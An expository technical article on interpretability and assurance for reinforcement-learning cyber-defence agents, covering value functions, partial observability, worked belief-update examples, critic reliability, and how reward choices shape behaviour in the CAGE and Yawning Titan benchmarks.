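# Interpretable value functions and assurance for learned cyber-defence policies under partial observability

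## What does a learned defender's value function say, and what is hidden from it?

In autonomous cyber defence, software protects computer networks by hardening systems, detecting intrusions and responding to them without a person directing each task. The main argument for it is that an intruder can cross a network in minutes, while human analysts are still sorting through alerts that are mostly noise. A joint report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the UK's Alan Turing Institute named reinforcement learning as the leading way to build such software. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns the behaviour that collects the most reward over time.

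Most of these agents learn using a value function, which estimates how much reward is still to come from the present situation. It is an obvious place to look for why a defensive agent cut off a server, or whether it is about to. But the estimate can only reflect its inputs, and those don't include which machines the attacker controls, the most important fact in network defence.

### What the agent observes, does and earns

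*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) describes the setup most research has converged on. A "blue" agent defends a network of machines (hosts), a "red" attacker with a fixed strategy tries to spread through it, and "green" agents sometimes simulate ordinary users. At each time step, the blue agent receives an observation, picks an action and collects a reward.

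The state is everything true of the network at a given moment. It is far too large to give to any algorithm, since one workstation's disk may hold a terabyte. The observation is a short list of numbers drawn from the state, such as one bit per host for whether a sensor has detected a compromise. The actions are high-level commands such as scan, block or restore. Specialists write the reward by hand, and it alone defines the agent's goal. Hicks and colleagues give the example of −2 when a host is compromised, −1 for restoring a host and +0.1 for taking no action.

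A defender's observations can contain very little evidence of an attack, as in an intrusion that *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) traces through a small test network. The intruder exploits a flaw in a public web server, and the only change in the defender's data is one alert that looks like every other malformed request that morning. The intruder then guesses a weak password on a second server, rewrites a maintenance script that runs with administrator rights, waits for it to run, and moves on to the database. Meanwhile, an administrator's routine health check produces a port scan that looks just like reconnaissance, and a backup job opens a remote session that overlaps with the attacker's. Every five seconds the defender receives alert counts, the status of each host, and any signals from decoys, but it never observes whether a host is compromised, whether the intruder has gained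 administrator rights, or what the intruder did last. Isolating the web server early would have stopped the attack but also disconnected its users.

Partial observability is the name for this condition, in which an agent gets signals but not the true state.

### Policies, values and critics

The definitions are easiest to state for an agent that does see the state, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, start there. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward function R(s, a). A policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. The value function of that policy is the total reward the agent can expect from a state onwards if it keeps following the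 policy:

V(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ T(s, π(s), s′) V(s′)

The sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the reward now plus the average value of the next state, discounted by γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Kaelbling and colleagues note that γ can also be read as the chance at each step that the process continues.

A value therefore depends on the policy as well as the state. The same half-infected network has a much higher value under a policy that will clean it up than under one that will do nothing.

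The related Q-function, Q(s, a), gives the value of taking action a in state s, whatever the policy would have chosen, and following the policy afterwards. If the Q-values for the best policy are accurate, the defender only has to choose the action with the highest Q-value.

Some defenders work this way. In *Learning Cyber Defence Tactics from Scratch with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Wiebe, Al Mallah and Li (2023) trained deep Q-network (DQN) agents, which use a neural network to estimate the value of every available action for the current observation and take the action with the highest value. During training, each experience moves the old estimate part of the way towards a new target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent also acts at random some of the time, so that it does not settle too early on the first thing that worked.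 Because the values in a DQN cause the behaviour, anyone who could read them would be reading the agent's reasons for acting, at least in the thin sense that a different ranking would have produced a different action.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the more common choice, is built differently. It trains an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates the value function, often as two neural networks. Training makes the actor slightly more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than the critic predicted, and slightly less likely to repeat those that turn out worse. The critic is not used after training, so an operator could delete it without changing the defender's behaviour.

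The critic of a PPO defender is evidence about how training shaped the actor, and may be a useful gauge of the situation, but it does not explain any particular decision. The two can disagree, for example when the critic's value estimate falls steeply while the actor keeps waiting. This matters in practice because PPO dominates the field. In *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) collected agents from a public network-defence contest, and most used some form of PPO. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, are unusual in having trained both PPO and DQN defenders on the same tasks.

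### From alerts to a belief

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) extends the model with a set of possible observations and a function O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a leads to state s′. The agent no longer observes s directly, so it cannot look up V(s).

The crudest remedy is to react to the latest observation alone. Kaelbling and colleagues use the example of a robot in an office building, which would then do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. Better is to remember, and the tidy way to remember is a belief, written b, which gives a probability to each possible state. After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

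b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over the old states s predicts how likely s′ is now, given the agent's previous belief and its action. The factor O then adjusts this prediction according to how likely the observation is in s′. The denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues rely on the fact that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that nothing further in the history of actions and observations would improve the agent's guess about the present state. The agent can therefore keep the belief and discard the logs, and the value function is again well defined, as a function V(b) of beliefs.

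Hammar, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Network Security Policies via Belief Aggregation and Rollout*, set up intrusion response in this form. They use costs instead of rewards, so lower values are better. In their example, a system runs several copies of a service, each either safe or compromised. The policy uses noisy alerts to decide which copies to restart from a fresh image. Their equation for the lowest achievable cost has the same form as the one above. It minimises, over actions, the expected immediate cost plus the discounted expected cost from the belief that the next alert leads to.

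The exact belief update is hard to compute for large networks. With two conditions per machine, K machines have 2 to the power K joint states, and the work per update grows with the square of that number. Thirteen machines already give 8,192 states and about 67 million pairs of states to consider at every step. Hammar and colleagues therefore use a particle filter, which replaces the full list of probabilities with a collection of sampled guesses at the true state. The share of guesses in which a machine is compromised estimates the probability that it is compromised, and this estimate approaches the exact belief as the number of guesses grows.

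Most learned defenders never compute a belief explicitly. Wiebe and colleagues give their agents recurrent networks, which carry a summary of past observations forward as a list of numbers, and Du and Kiekintveld's defender also acts on a learned internal state. These summaries may come to function as beliefs, but training does not require them to, and the numbers are not labelled with what they represent.

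### One server with noisy alerts

An example with a single server is small enough to work through by hand. The server is either clean or compromised, and its condition does not change while the agent watches it. At each step it raises an alert with probability 0.6 if compromised and 0.1 if clean. The agent can isolate the server, which carries a penalty of 1 in either case for the lost service, or wait, which carries a penalty of 5 if the server is compromised and none if it is clean.

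If b is the believed probability of compromise, waiting has an expected cost of 5b and isolating has a cost of 1. The lowest expected cost over one step is therefore min(5b, 1). This is a complete value function, which rises in a straight line until b = 0.2 and is flat after that. The agent should isolate when b is above 0.2 and wait when it is below, a kind of rule called a threshold policy.

The server's condition is fixed, so the belief update has no prediction step. An alert changes the belief from b to 0.6b / (0.6b + 0.1(1 − b)), and a quiet step changes it to 0.4b / (0.4b + 0.9(1 − b)). If one server in fifty is compromised at the start, b = 0.02, and the first alert raises it to 0.012 / 0.110, or about 0.109.

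| What the agent has observed | Belief b | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of isolating | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1 | Wait |
| One alert | 0.109 | 0.55 | 1 | Wait |
| Two alerts | 0.424 | 2.12 | 1 | Isolate |
| Two alerts, then a quiet step | 0.246 | 1.23 | 1 | Isolate |

An alert multiplies the odds of compromise by six and a quiet step multiplies them by four-ninths, so one quiet step does not cancel the effect of the second alert.

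At b = 0.424, isolating the server is right even though it is more likely to be clean than compromised. About 58 of every hundred servers the agent isolates at that belief will turn out to have been clean, so a reviewer judging by hindsight would count most of those isolations as mistakes. Kaelbling and colleagues warn more generally against letting an agent act on the most probable state alone, because the decision must also account for how uncertain the agent is.

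The value after one alert, 0.55, is an average over two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. Either the server is clean and waiting carries no penalty, or it is compromised and waiting carries a penalty of 5, so the actual penalty is never 0.55.

The value of the hidden information is the difference between the agent's expected cost and that of an observer who can see whether a server is compromised. The observer would isolate only compromised servers, at an expected cost of 1 × b. After one alert, that is 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the agent, so not knowing the server's true condition accounts for about 0.44, or four-fifths, of the agent's expected cost. The difference is largest at the threshold, where the agent's expected cost is 1 whether or not it isolates the server, and the observer's is 0.2.

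The agent also needs memory, because if it reacted only to the current alert, it would treat every alert as the first, arrive at 0.109 each time, and never isolate anything.

The one-step cost leaves out the value of the additional alarm reading that the defender gets by waiting. A calculation over many steps would include it. A POMDP does not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information, since most actions do some of both.

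### The CAGE tasks

Researchers train agents in simulators because learning by trial and error is too risky on a real network. The CAGE Challenges are the most widely used of these simulators. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence-research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, launched them in August 2021. Two of the challenges appear throughout the literature.

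CAGE-2 has one defender and 13 hosts in three subnets: user machines, enterprise servers, and an operational subnet containing the server that the attacker is trying to reach. Bates and colleagues report that the observation has 52 bits, four per host, and that the agent chooses among 145 actions. Two of these are doing nothing and monitoring the whole network. The other 143 come from applying eleven kinds of action to each of the 13 hosts. These kinds include analysing the host, planting one of eight decoys, and two ways of evicting an intruder, Remove and Restore. As Kiely and colleagues explain, Remove works only if the intruder has not yet gained administrator (root) access, while Restore always works but carries a penalty. The right choice therefore depends on whether the intruder has root access, which the agent may not be able to observe.

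The attacker follows one of three scripts. B-line uses prior knowledge of the network to go straight to the operational server, Meander takes over each subnet in turn, and Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the defender can recognise that there is no attack. At each step, the defender loses 0.1 points for each user host the attacker fully controls, 1 for each server the attacker fully controls, 1 for using Restore, and 10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server. The attacker's first foothold, which the defender cannot remove, carries no penalty. The best possible total is zero. One of the strongest entries lost about 3.5 points over 30 steps against B-line and about 16.6 over 100 steps against Meander.

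A CAGE-2 value estimate combines expected penalties into one number, so it doesn't show which events they come from. If we ignore discounting, an estimate of −3 could stand for three planned restores, one server under the attacker's control for three steps, or a 30% chance of a single disruption of the operational server.

CAGE-4 replaces the lone defender with a team. In *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025), Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues explain the change by the difficulty of scaling one agent to a large enterprise network. According to the task's official description, TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, five agents guard a military network. Four defend one security zone each, and the fifth defends the headquarters' three zones. A contractor's network is undefended and always gives the attacker a way in. Each zone has one to six servers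 and three to ten user machines, and these numbers are redrawn for every 500-step episode. Actions take time, and an agent that starts a Restore cannot start anything else for five steps. Penalties are mainly for disruption to users, whether the attacker or a defender caused it, and they rise to 10 points for failures in whichever zone is running the current mission.

In CAGE-4, an ordinary user's action sets off a false alarm about 1% of the time. The attacker's fast scan raises an alert 75% of the time, and its slow, stealthy scan 25%. No single figure can replace the 0.6 in the one-server example, because the right figure depends on how stealthy the attacker is being, which the defender can't see.

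The changing layout also rules out methods that memorise one network. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) presents KEEP, which treats the network as a graph of connected hosts. Each of the five agents learns its own policy for its own part of the network. KEEP came fifth in the contest, the best result for an entry that did not rely on hand-written heuristics. KEEP and a later system, H-MARL Expert, have since become the two standard baselines. Both use PPO, so neither uses its critic to choose actions.

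### Where learned defenders stand

Learned defence remains a research subject. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) write in their November audit of CAGE-4, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, that they know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning. They also found that scores on the benchmark measure less than readers assume. The CSET report had earlier concluded, from a literature review and 23 interviews with specialists in government, universities and industry, that nobody had deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally. Neither source checked every organisation, and a company or an intelligence service might well keep such a system secret, but the published surveys that Rice and colleagues cite support the same conclusion.

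Rice and colleagues note that production systems already run playbooks, which automatically isolate or reimage a machine when an event matches a known signature. A learned defender differs in that its policy comes from training rather than from rules that someone wrote and can read back.

Du and Kiekintveld's FOE-Dreamer, also from November 2026, comes closest to training under real conditions. It learned without a separate simulator, in what they call an operational network. This was an emulated network of eight virtual machines running real software with real vulnerabilities, along with scripted users and two scripted attackers. The defender builds a predictive model of the network from experience and does most of its practice inside that model. Three days of training on one graphics processor, with eight copies of the network running in parallel, leave time for at most about 4,100 episodes.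 On a scale where zero is perfect, FOE-Dreamer ended at −48 against a cautious attacker and −38 against a bold one. Rainbow, a standard learning method that builds no such model, reached −102 and −76 in the same time, and a rule-based defender modelled on expert practice scored −138 and −88. During training, FOE-Dreamer was given records of the attacker's true actions as prediction targets, an advantage Rainbow did not have. Du and Kiekintveld have not tested it on attackers it did not train against, and they caution that three days in the testbed does not mean three days on a production network.

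## Why is a trained value function hard to inspect?

Anyone with a copy of a trained defender can print its value estimate at every step, but the number is harder to interpret, for several unrelated reasons. It combines many possible futures, and the network computes it from inputs that look the same in situations needing different responses. If the network has a memory, it is stored in unlabelled units. In a PPO defender, the network that produces the estimate may also play no part in choosing the action.

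### One number for many futures

Once penalties have been added into a single value, such as the −3 in CAGE-2, no analysis of that number alone can separate them. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove the general point with a small example. An agent starts at a fork where each branch leads to a second choice, between rewards of 2 and 1. Both branches are worth 2 to an agent that chooses well, so the value at the fork is 2 whichever branch the agent will take. A defender might likewise expect the same total penalty from restoring the web server now as from waiting to restore the database later, but an operator who has to warn users would want to know which the defender will do.

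The proof concerns a value taken by itself, so it does not rule out running the policy forward in a simulator to see where it goes. Yau and colleagues point out that such a run shows what the agent does in the simulator, which can differ from the futures that went into its values, for instance when the agent learned from too few examples. In network defence, the run also has to start from a guess about which machines the attacker controls.

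Their remedy is to record the missing information during training. Each time the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates a table of how often it expects to visit every situation in the future. Multiplying each situation's expected visits by its reward and adding the results reproduces the Q-value exactly, provided the Q-values and the table both start at zero. In blackjack, the table showed that a badly trained agent stopped drawing cards too early because it overestimated its chance of going bust. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks, which start from random numbers, but the method still gave useful results with them. The agent has to build the table during training, so the method does not help someone who receives a defender that is already trained.

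*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes a different split, by time step and type of reward. For CAGE-2, this would separate restore penalties from disruptions of the operational server and show when each was likely to occur.

### Situations that look the same

Aliasing merges different hidden situations that look the same to the agent. According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), this can happen because the observation leaves out the difference, the network compresses it away, or the network fails to combine past observations properly.

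CAGE-2's observations hide differences that matter a great deal. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, reconstructed the task's observation rules from its documentation and source code. In their model, a host gives the same reading after a scan as after an exploit that the intrusion detector missed. A host that the attacker scanned a while ago and left alone also gives the same reading as one where the attacker has just gained root access, unless the defender spends its turn analysing that host. The model has about 10<sup>39</sup> states but only about 360 million possible observations, because each of its 11 hosts can give only six readings. Many of the states that share an observation differ in ways that hardly affect the outcome, such as which services the attacker has catalogued on an unimportant machine. Researchers still often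 leave partial observability unaddressed. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning in security, found clear cases of this in 20 of 66 papers.

In the one-server example, aliasing averages the values of first and second alerts into one estimate. Suppose one alert in five is a second alert, the rest are first alerts, and the agent sees only the current alert. Waiting costs 0.55 on average after a first alert and 2.12 after a second, so its mean cost over all alerts is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 2.12, or 0.86. Isolating always costs 1, so an agent that has to treat all alerts alike does best by always waiting.

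| Situation | Share of alerts | True cost of waiting | Value from a critic without memory | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First alert | 80% | 0.55 | 0.86 | Wait |
| Second alert | 20% | 2.12 | 0.86 | Isolate |

An agent with memory would wait after a first alert and isolate after a second, at a mean cost of 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.64. Lacking memory therefore adds 0.22 to the mean cost per alert.

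The critic's 0.86 is the correct average for an agent with those inputs, and more training would not change it. But it is more than 1.5 times the true cost after a first alert and less than half the true cost after a second. An operator watching the critic during an attack would see no change when the second alert came in.

The estimate also depends on the mix of alerts in training. If more than about 29% of alerts were second alerts, the mean cost of waiting would exceed 1, and the best memoryless policy would switch from never isolating to isolating at every alert. The cost of waiting after a first alert would still be 0.55.

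Developers can instead train the critic on the true state, which the simulator records. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, show that this creates the opposite problem. An agent with memory may act differently in the same true state depending on what it remembers, so the state alone has no single value and the critic needs the history as well. In the example, a compromised server leads to a loss of 5 after one alert, when the agent waits, and 1 after two, when it isolates the server.

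### Memory without labels

In the one-server example, the agent's whole memory is the belief b. A recurrent network that had learned the same task would instead carry perhaps 64 unlabelled numbers. It could store a record of an earlier alert in one of these numbers or in a pattern across all of them. Swapping two units together with all their connections changes no output, so a unit's position doesn't indicate its meaning, and a second training run may arrange the memory differently. Researchers can test whether the units jointly track something like a belief, but they can't read it directly as they can read b.

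A simpler memory is possible in some cases. *Recurrent Value Functions* (2019) notes that standard recurrent networks use many parameters to infer the hidden state and may need a lot of data to learn to preserve it. Its alternative learns one extra number per observation, which sets how much weight to give the current value estimate and how much to give the earlier one. A person can read this number directly. In a test with two look-alike states whose true values were 0.9 and −0.9, the method learned to ignore the ambiguous observation and estimated both values almost exactly. It works there because the earlier states already reveal which way things are going, but they would not if an attacker began quietly.

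Memory can also be out of date, which *Towards Safe World Models* treats as a separate cause of failure. Suppose an administrator rebuilds the server between two alerts, which returns its chance of compromise to one in fifty. The next alert should then count as a first alert, with a waiting cost of 0.55. A network that failed to clear its memory would still estimate the cost at 2.12.

### A readable critic with the wrong curvature

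In the alert example, the critic at least had the right average. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, August 2026) gives a case where the critic is wrong by a factor of fifteen, even though its whole formula fits on one line. The case is not a security task but a linear-quadratic control problem, a textbook type in which variables affect each other in proportion to their size and costs are quadratic. Gözel can solve it exactly, whereas *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) gives an upper bound on the error from aliasing.

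The problem has two coordinates, v and z. The agent observes v and tries to keep it near zero. The hidden coordinate z pushes v up or down, fluctuates at random, and takes about one unit of time to fade. The agent reads v and sets a correction u twenty times per unit of time. After each correction, v changes at the rate z + u. The running cost is v² + u². The policies have the form u = −kv, where the gain k sets how strongly the agent corrects.

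For a controller that uses only the current reading of v, the best gain is 1.649, which gives an average cost of 0.2196. The best possible controller, which infers z from the whole record of v, achieves 0.1989. Using only the current reading raises the average cost by just 10.4%, so not seeing z seems to be a minor handicap.

The critic is the formula θ₀ + θ₁v + θ₂v², and the true value function has exactly this form. The coefficient θ₂, the curvature, measures how steeply the expected cost rises as v moves away from zero.

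The trouble starts with a fact about any quantity that has settled into a steady pattern. Write Δ for the change in v between one reading and the next, and E for an average. In a steady pattern, the average of (v + Δ)² equals the average of v², and therefore

E[vΔ] = −½ E[Δ²]

The left side measures how strongly v tends to return towards zero. The right side is small because v moves little between readings. So v seems to return only weakly no matter how strongly the agent corrects it, because z continually reintroduces the deviation that the corrections remove.

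The critic learns by comparing each value with the cost of the current step plus the discounted value at the next reading. If one large v usually follows another, the cost of being away from zero appears to persist. This critic has no term for z that could account for the persistence, so training can only raise θ₂.

At gain k, the true curvature is about (1 + k²) / (2k + ρ). The numerator is the running cost per unit of v², including the cost of the correction. The denominator is the rate at which the correction shrinks a squared deviation, plus a discount rate ρ of 0.05. At the best gain, the curvature is 3.72 / 3.35, or 1.11. The critic's estimate is 16.7, which the formula would give if the denominator were about 0.22, meaning that deviations hardly shrank.

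The critic overestimates the cost of every deviation, so the actor corrects more strongly. The actor's average update is zero only at a gain of 24.79, where the cost is 0.2964, 35% higher than that of the best policy of the same form. Gözel started six training runs at the best gain, and all six drifted away from it, reaching gains of about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps. There is no proof that such runs eventually reach 24.79. With a critic that also observes z, the average update is zero at the best gain, which identifies aliasing as the cause.

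Anyone can read all three of this critic's coefficients, but a person who doesn't already know the answer would find 16.7 no more suspicious than 1.11.

A longer lookahead did help. PPO's λ setting controls how long the learner adds up observed costs before using the critic's estimate for the rest. At λ = 0, it relies on the critic after a single step. Raising λ to 0.95 changes the final cost very little, but between 0.98 and 0.99 the excess cost almost disappears. At 0.99, the learner adds up observed costs over about four time units on average. By then, most of z's influence has faded and its effect is already in the sum, so the critic's error has little effect. The safe setting depends on how long this hidden influence lasts, and half of the excess was gone once the lookahead covered roughly two to three and a half times that duration.

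Adding memory did not have the same effect. Gözel trained PPO agents with neural networks on the problem, giving some only the current reading and others the last 32 readings, which contain enough information to estimate z. At λ = 0.9, the median cost was 0.3175 without the history and 0.3165 with it. At λ = 0.99, it was 0.2338 without the history and 0.2265 with it. The networks apparently never learned to use the history, whereas a longer lookahead changes the training target and so doesn't depend on the network learning this. The results are weak evidence against memory in general, because an earlier version of the code did show a benefit from memory in shorter runs and the experiments did not include recurrent networks. They are still a reason for caution about the saving of 0.22 per alert in the one-server example, which assumes that the agent makes full use of what it remembers.

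### Separate networks for values and actions

A PPO defender's critic is not used after training and may share no parameters with the actor. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026), for example, uses separate actor and critic networks for its CAGE-2 defenders, each with two hidden layers of 256 units.

In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) tested whether separate actor and critic networks encode the same information. They trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels, and compared each network's internal features with those of a design where the actor and critic share features. The critic's features held 35% more information about which training level the agent was in, and the actor's held 20% less. The actor's features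 held 23% more information about which action was taken between two moments, and the critic's held 48% less. Both networks held more information about value than the shared design, so the actor did encode how well things were going. But finding that a defender's critic recognised a particular computer network layout would be no reason to think the policy responded to that layout too.

*Multi-Agent Actor-Critics in Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024) describes training one central critic for a whole team of defenders, while each agent's policy uses its own local observations. The critic's estimate can then depend on information that no single defender has when it acts.

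### How well critics rank situations

A critic that does not make decisions could still be a useful gauge if it ranks better situations above worse ones. Recent work has measured this ranking ability in language models and a toy maze rather than in network defence.

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (September 2026), Li, Yan and colleagues describe a defect they call value flattening, in which the critic's estimate stays nearly level while the true value changes sharply during an episode. To estimate the true value, they stopped a language model partway through a maths answer, let it finish from that point at least 128 times, and counted how often it got the answer right. The critic missed many of the sharp changes, and its estimate sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Flattening also appeared in FrozenLake, a grid maze with holes in the ice, and was worse in larger mazes.

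The training target is part of the explanation. The reward comes only at the end, so every step of a successful answer has the same target, 1. If the critic predicts 0.2 at the first of two steps and 0.8 at the second, its mean squared error is (0.64 + 0.04) / 2, or 0.34. A flat prediction of 0.5 at both steps has a lower error on this episode, 0.25. Accurate values would still have the lowest error when averaged over enough successes and failures, so the distortion comes from limited training and is not a permanent bias. Li and colleagues also found that neighbouring steps, which share nearly all their text, push the critic's parameters in almost the same direction. Training the critic at only three or four well-spaced points per answer cut its error by 11% to 36%, depending on the point in the answer, and raised the smaller model's average maths score from 37.6% to 45.6%.

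It is unclear how much of this applies to CAGE-2. Penalties there can arrive at every step, so the targets vary within an episode and the tendency towards a flat estimate should be weaker. But successive observations are still very similar, because one step normally changes few of the 52 bits.

Critics seem better at telling good episodes from bad ones than at finding the step that made the difference. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that, near the end of maths answers, an ordinary PPO critic valued a successful answer above a failed one 78% of the time, but the step-to-step changes in its estimates had almost no correlation with the true changes. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), also using maths, tested only whether the critic got the direction of each change right. The critic did so 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, no better than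 chance. In one answer, the model wrongly stated that an equation had a single solution, and its chance of success fell by 0.992 while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's critic drifted towards the average score for each question, which gives no guidance about individual steps. A defender's critic with the same weakness could distinguish a lost network from a safe one but fail to detect the moment of intrusion.

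An operator most needs to compare two responses available at the same moment. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (November 2026), Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested such comparisons in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. They tried different actions from the same point, had the critic value each result, and played on three times from each to see which action did better. The critic correctly ordered 57% of the 195 pairs whose success rates differed. Most gaps between its two values were tiny, with a median of 0.008. It was right for 53% of pairs in the smaller half of the gaps and 71% in the largest quarter. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded all three times and the other never did, and the critic ordered 11 of these correctly. Three attempts measure an action's merit only roughly, so some of the critic's apparent mistakes may be measurement error.

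Even this critic improved decisions. The agent completed 70.4% of tasks when the critic chose among four candidate actions at every step, compared with 56.9% when a majority vote among the candidates decided. Most steps in such a game probably matter little, so a critic can help if it gets the few large differences between actions right, even if it ranks the rest unreliably. An operator could likewise use a defender's critic to investigate large differences between responses and ignore small ones, but someone would first have to measure how large a difference must be to be worth investigating on that network.

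## Does a high value mean that the network is safe?

Even a critic that ranks every situation correctly may not show whether the network is safe, because its values forecast a reward that someone chose. In the one-server example, the penalty for isolating the server is 1, so the agent isolates it after two alerts. If the designer had set the penalty at 3, the agent would still wait after two alerts, when the expected loss from waiting is 2.12, and would isolate only after a third, when it is 4.08. With a penalty of 6, the agent would never isolate the server, because the expected loss from waiting can't exceed 5. All three value functions are correct for their rewards, yet they lead to different actions on the same evidence about the intruder.

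### One network, several values

Even the sign of a value can depend on an arbitrary choice of reward, so a positive value does not show that the network is safe. Bates and colleagues trained defenders in Yawning Titan, a simulator that reduces a network to a set of linked machines. In one experiment, the reward was 1 − c for every step with no compromised machine and −c for every other step. Changing c adds the same constant to all rewards, which does not change the best policy. But if the attacker permanently controls every machine, the value is −c / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.92, the value is −12.5 when c is 1, zero when c is 0, and +6.25 when c is −0.5.

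The constant did affect learning at first, because the actor and critic in a standard implementation of PPO share a limit on the size of each update, and the large value targets used up most of it. Bates and colleagues then gave the two networks separate limits and tuned the training a little. After that, for every c they tried, at least 23 of 25 runs found the best policy, provided the attacker and defender moved in a fixed order. So defenders that protect a network equally well can have critics that assign different values to the same situations but rank them the same way.

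### What the defender learns to protect

The choice of reward usually changes behaviour too. To compare defenders trained on different rewards, Bates and colleagues needed a measure that didn't depend on any of them. They counted the compromised machines in the middle and at the end of each step and took the larger number. They included the mid-step count because a defender may clean a machine just before the simulator calculates the reward, which then doesn't reflect the compromise. They trained 25 agents on each reward and ran each agent for 1,000 episodes.

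One of the rewards deducted a point only when the attacker held every machine. In Yawning Titan, with the attacker moving first, defenders trained on this reward had a mean total reward of 0.0, the best possible, while an average of 9.3 machines were compromised across networks of 2 to 50 machines. An accurate critic for such a defender would predict a perfect score throughout. The reward also gives defenders less to learn from as they improve, because the penalty becomes rare.

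That reward is plainly too lax, but the standard CAGE-2 reward has a subtler problem. The penalty for a Restore equals the penalty for one step with an enterprise server under the attacker's control, or ten steps with a user machine. The defender therefore recovers the penalty for restoring a server almost at once but may not recover it for a user machine, even though the attacker has to go through the user machines to reach the servers. Bates and colleagues compared this reward with a sparse one, which gives 1 point for each step with no compromised machine and the attacker still confined to the user subnet. They used the B-line attacker and MiniCAGE, a faster rewrite of CAGE-2 with bugs removed.

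| Average per 100-step episode, unless stated | Standard reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restores of enterprise servers | 57.36 | 3.01 |
| Restores of user machines | 16.31 | 62.93 |
| Privileged access to enterprise servers | 21.80 | 1.31 |
| Privileged access to the operational server | 8.12 | 0.33 |
| Privileged access to user machines | 4.20 | 20.64 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |
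| Compromised machines at each step | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| Standard CAGE-2 score per step | −0.99 | −1.37 |

The agents trained on the standard reward repeatedly contested control of the enterprise servers, one stage from the attacker's target. Those trained on the sparse reward mostly confined the attacker to the user machines. They also restored fewer machines in total, even though their reward did not penalise restoring. The sparse-reward agents had fewer compromised machines on average but a worse mean score on the standard scale.

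Bates and colleagues consider the sparse reward better aligned with network security, and argue that keeping an intruder next to a critical server would be untenable in practice. But the agents trained on the sparse reward let the attacker disrupt the operational server about nine times as often as those trained on the standard reward, and preventing this disruption is the point of the scenario. They also had more compromised machines in the worst 5% of evaluations, 3.11 against 2.02. An operator who fears disruption most could reasonably choose the standard-reward agents.

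Counting compromised machines also leaves out how the defence affects users. When the attacker moved first in Yawning Titan, agents trained on the sparse reward restored a machine at each of the 100 steps. This was the best possible defence by that measure, but on a working network it would constantly take machines out of service. Hicks and colleagues warn that a defender trained without simulated users may learn to stop attackers in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic.

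### What a CAGE-4 score contains

CAGE-4 does simulate users, and its reward includes a penalty for the work they lose. To audit how far its scores can be trusted, Rice and colleagues reran the benchmark's two reference defenders in a fixed software environment, using 100 episodes under each of four random seeds. KEEP averaged −191.34, compared with a published −193.68, and H-MARL Expert averaged −131.34, compared with −129.53. For scale, a defender that does nothing scores −6,592.68. The rerun closely reproduced the published scores, but those scores measure less about defence than they seem to.

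Each score includes a one-point penalty for every Restore. According to the simulator's code, this is a flat penalty for the machine's downtime, which is reasonable, but the README's reward tables omit it. On the set of episodes that Rice and colleagues used for comparisons, KEEP lost 187.32 points, and 41.4% of that came from its roughly 77 Restores per episode. H-MARL Expert restored about half as often, and the penalty made up 27.3% of its loss. KEEP lost 50.89 points more than H-MARL Expert, and 40.3 of those points came from the difference in Restore penalties. This doesn't explain why KEEP restores more, but someone who saw only the scores would probably attribute the gap to damage by the attacker. A critic trained on this reward also learns to predict the Restore penalties.

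The simulator also deducts the point for a Restore that it never carries out. If an agent receives a new command while an earlier action is still running, the simulator discards the new command without an error message. The observation described in the documentation doesn't include whether the agent is busy, so both reference defenders use their own code to check.

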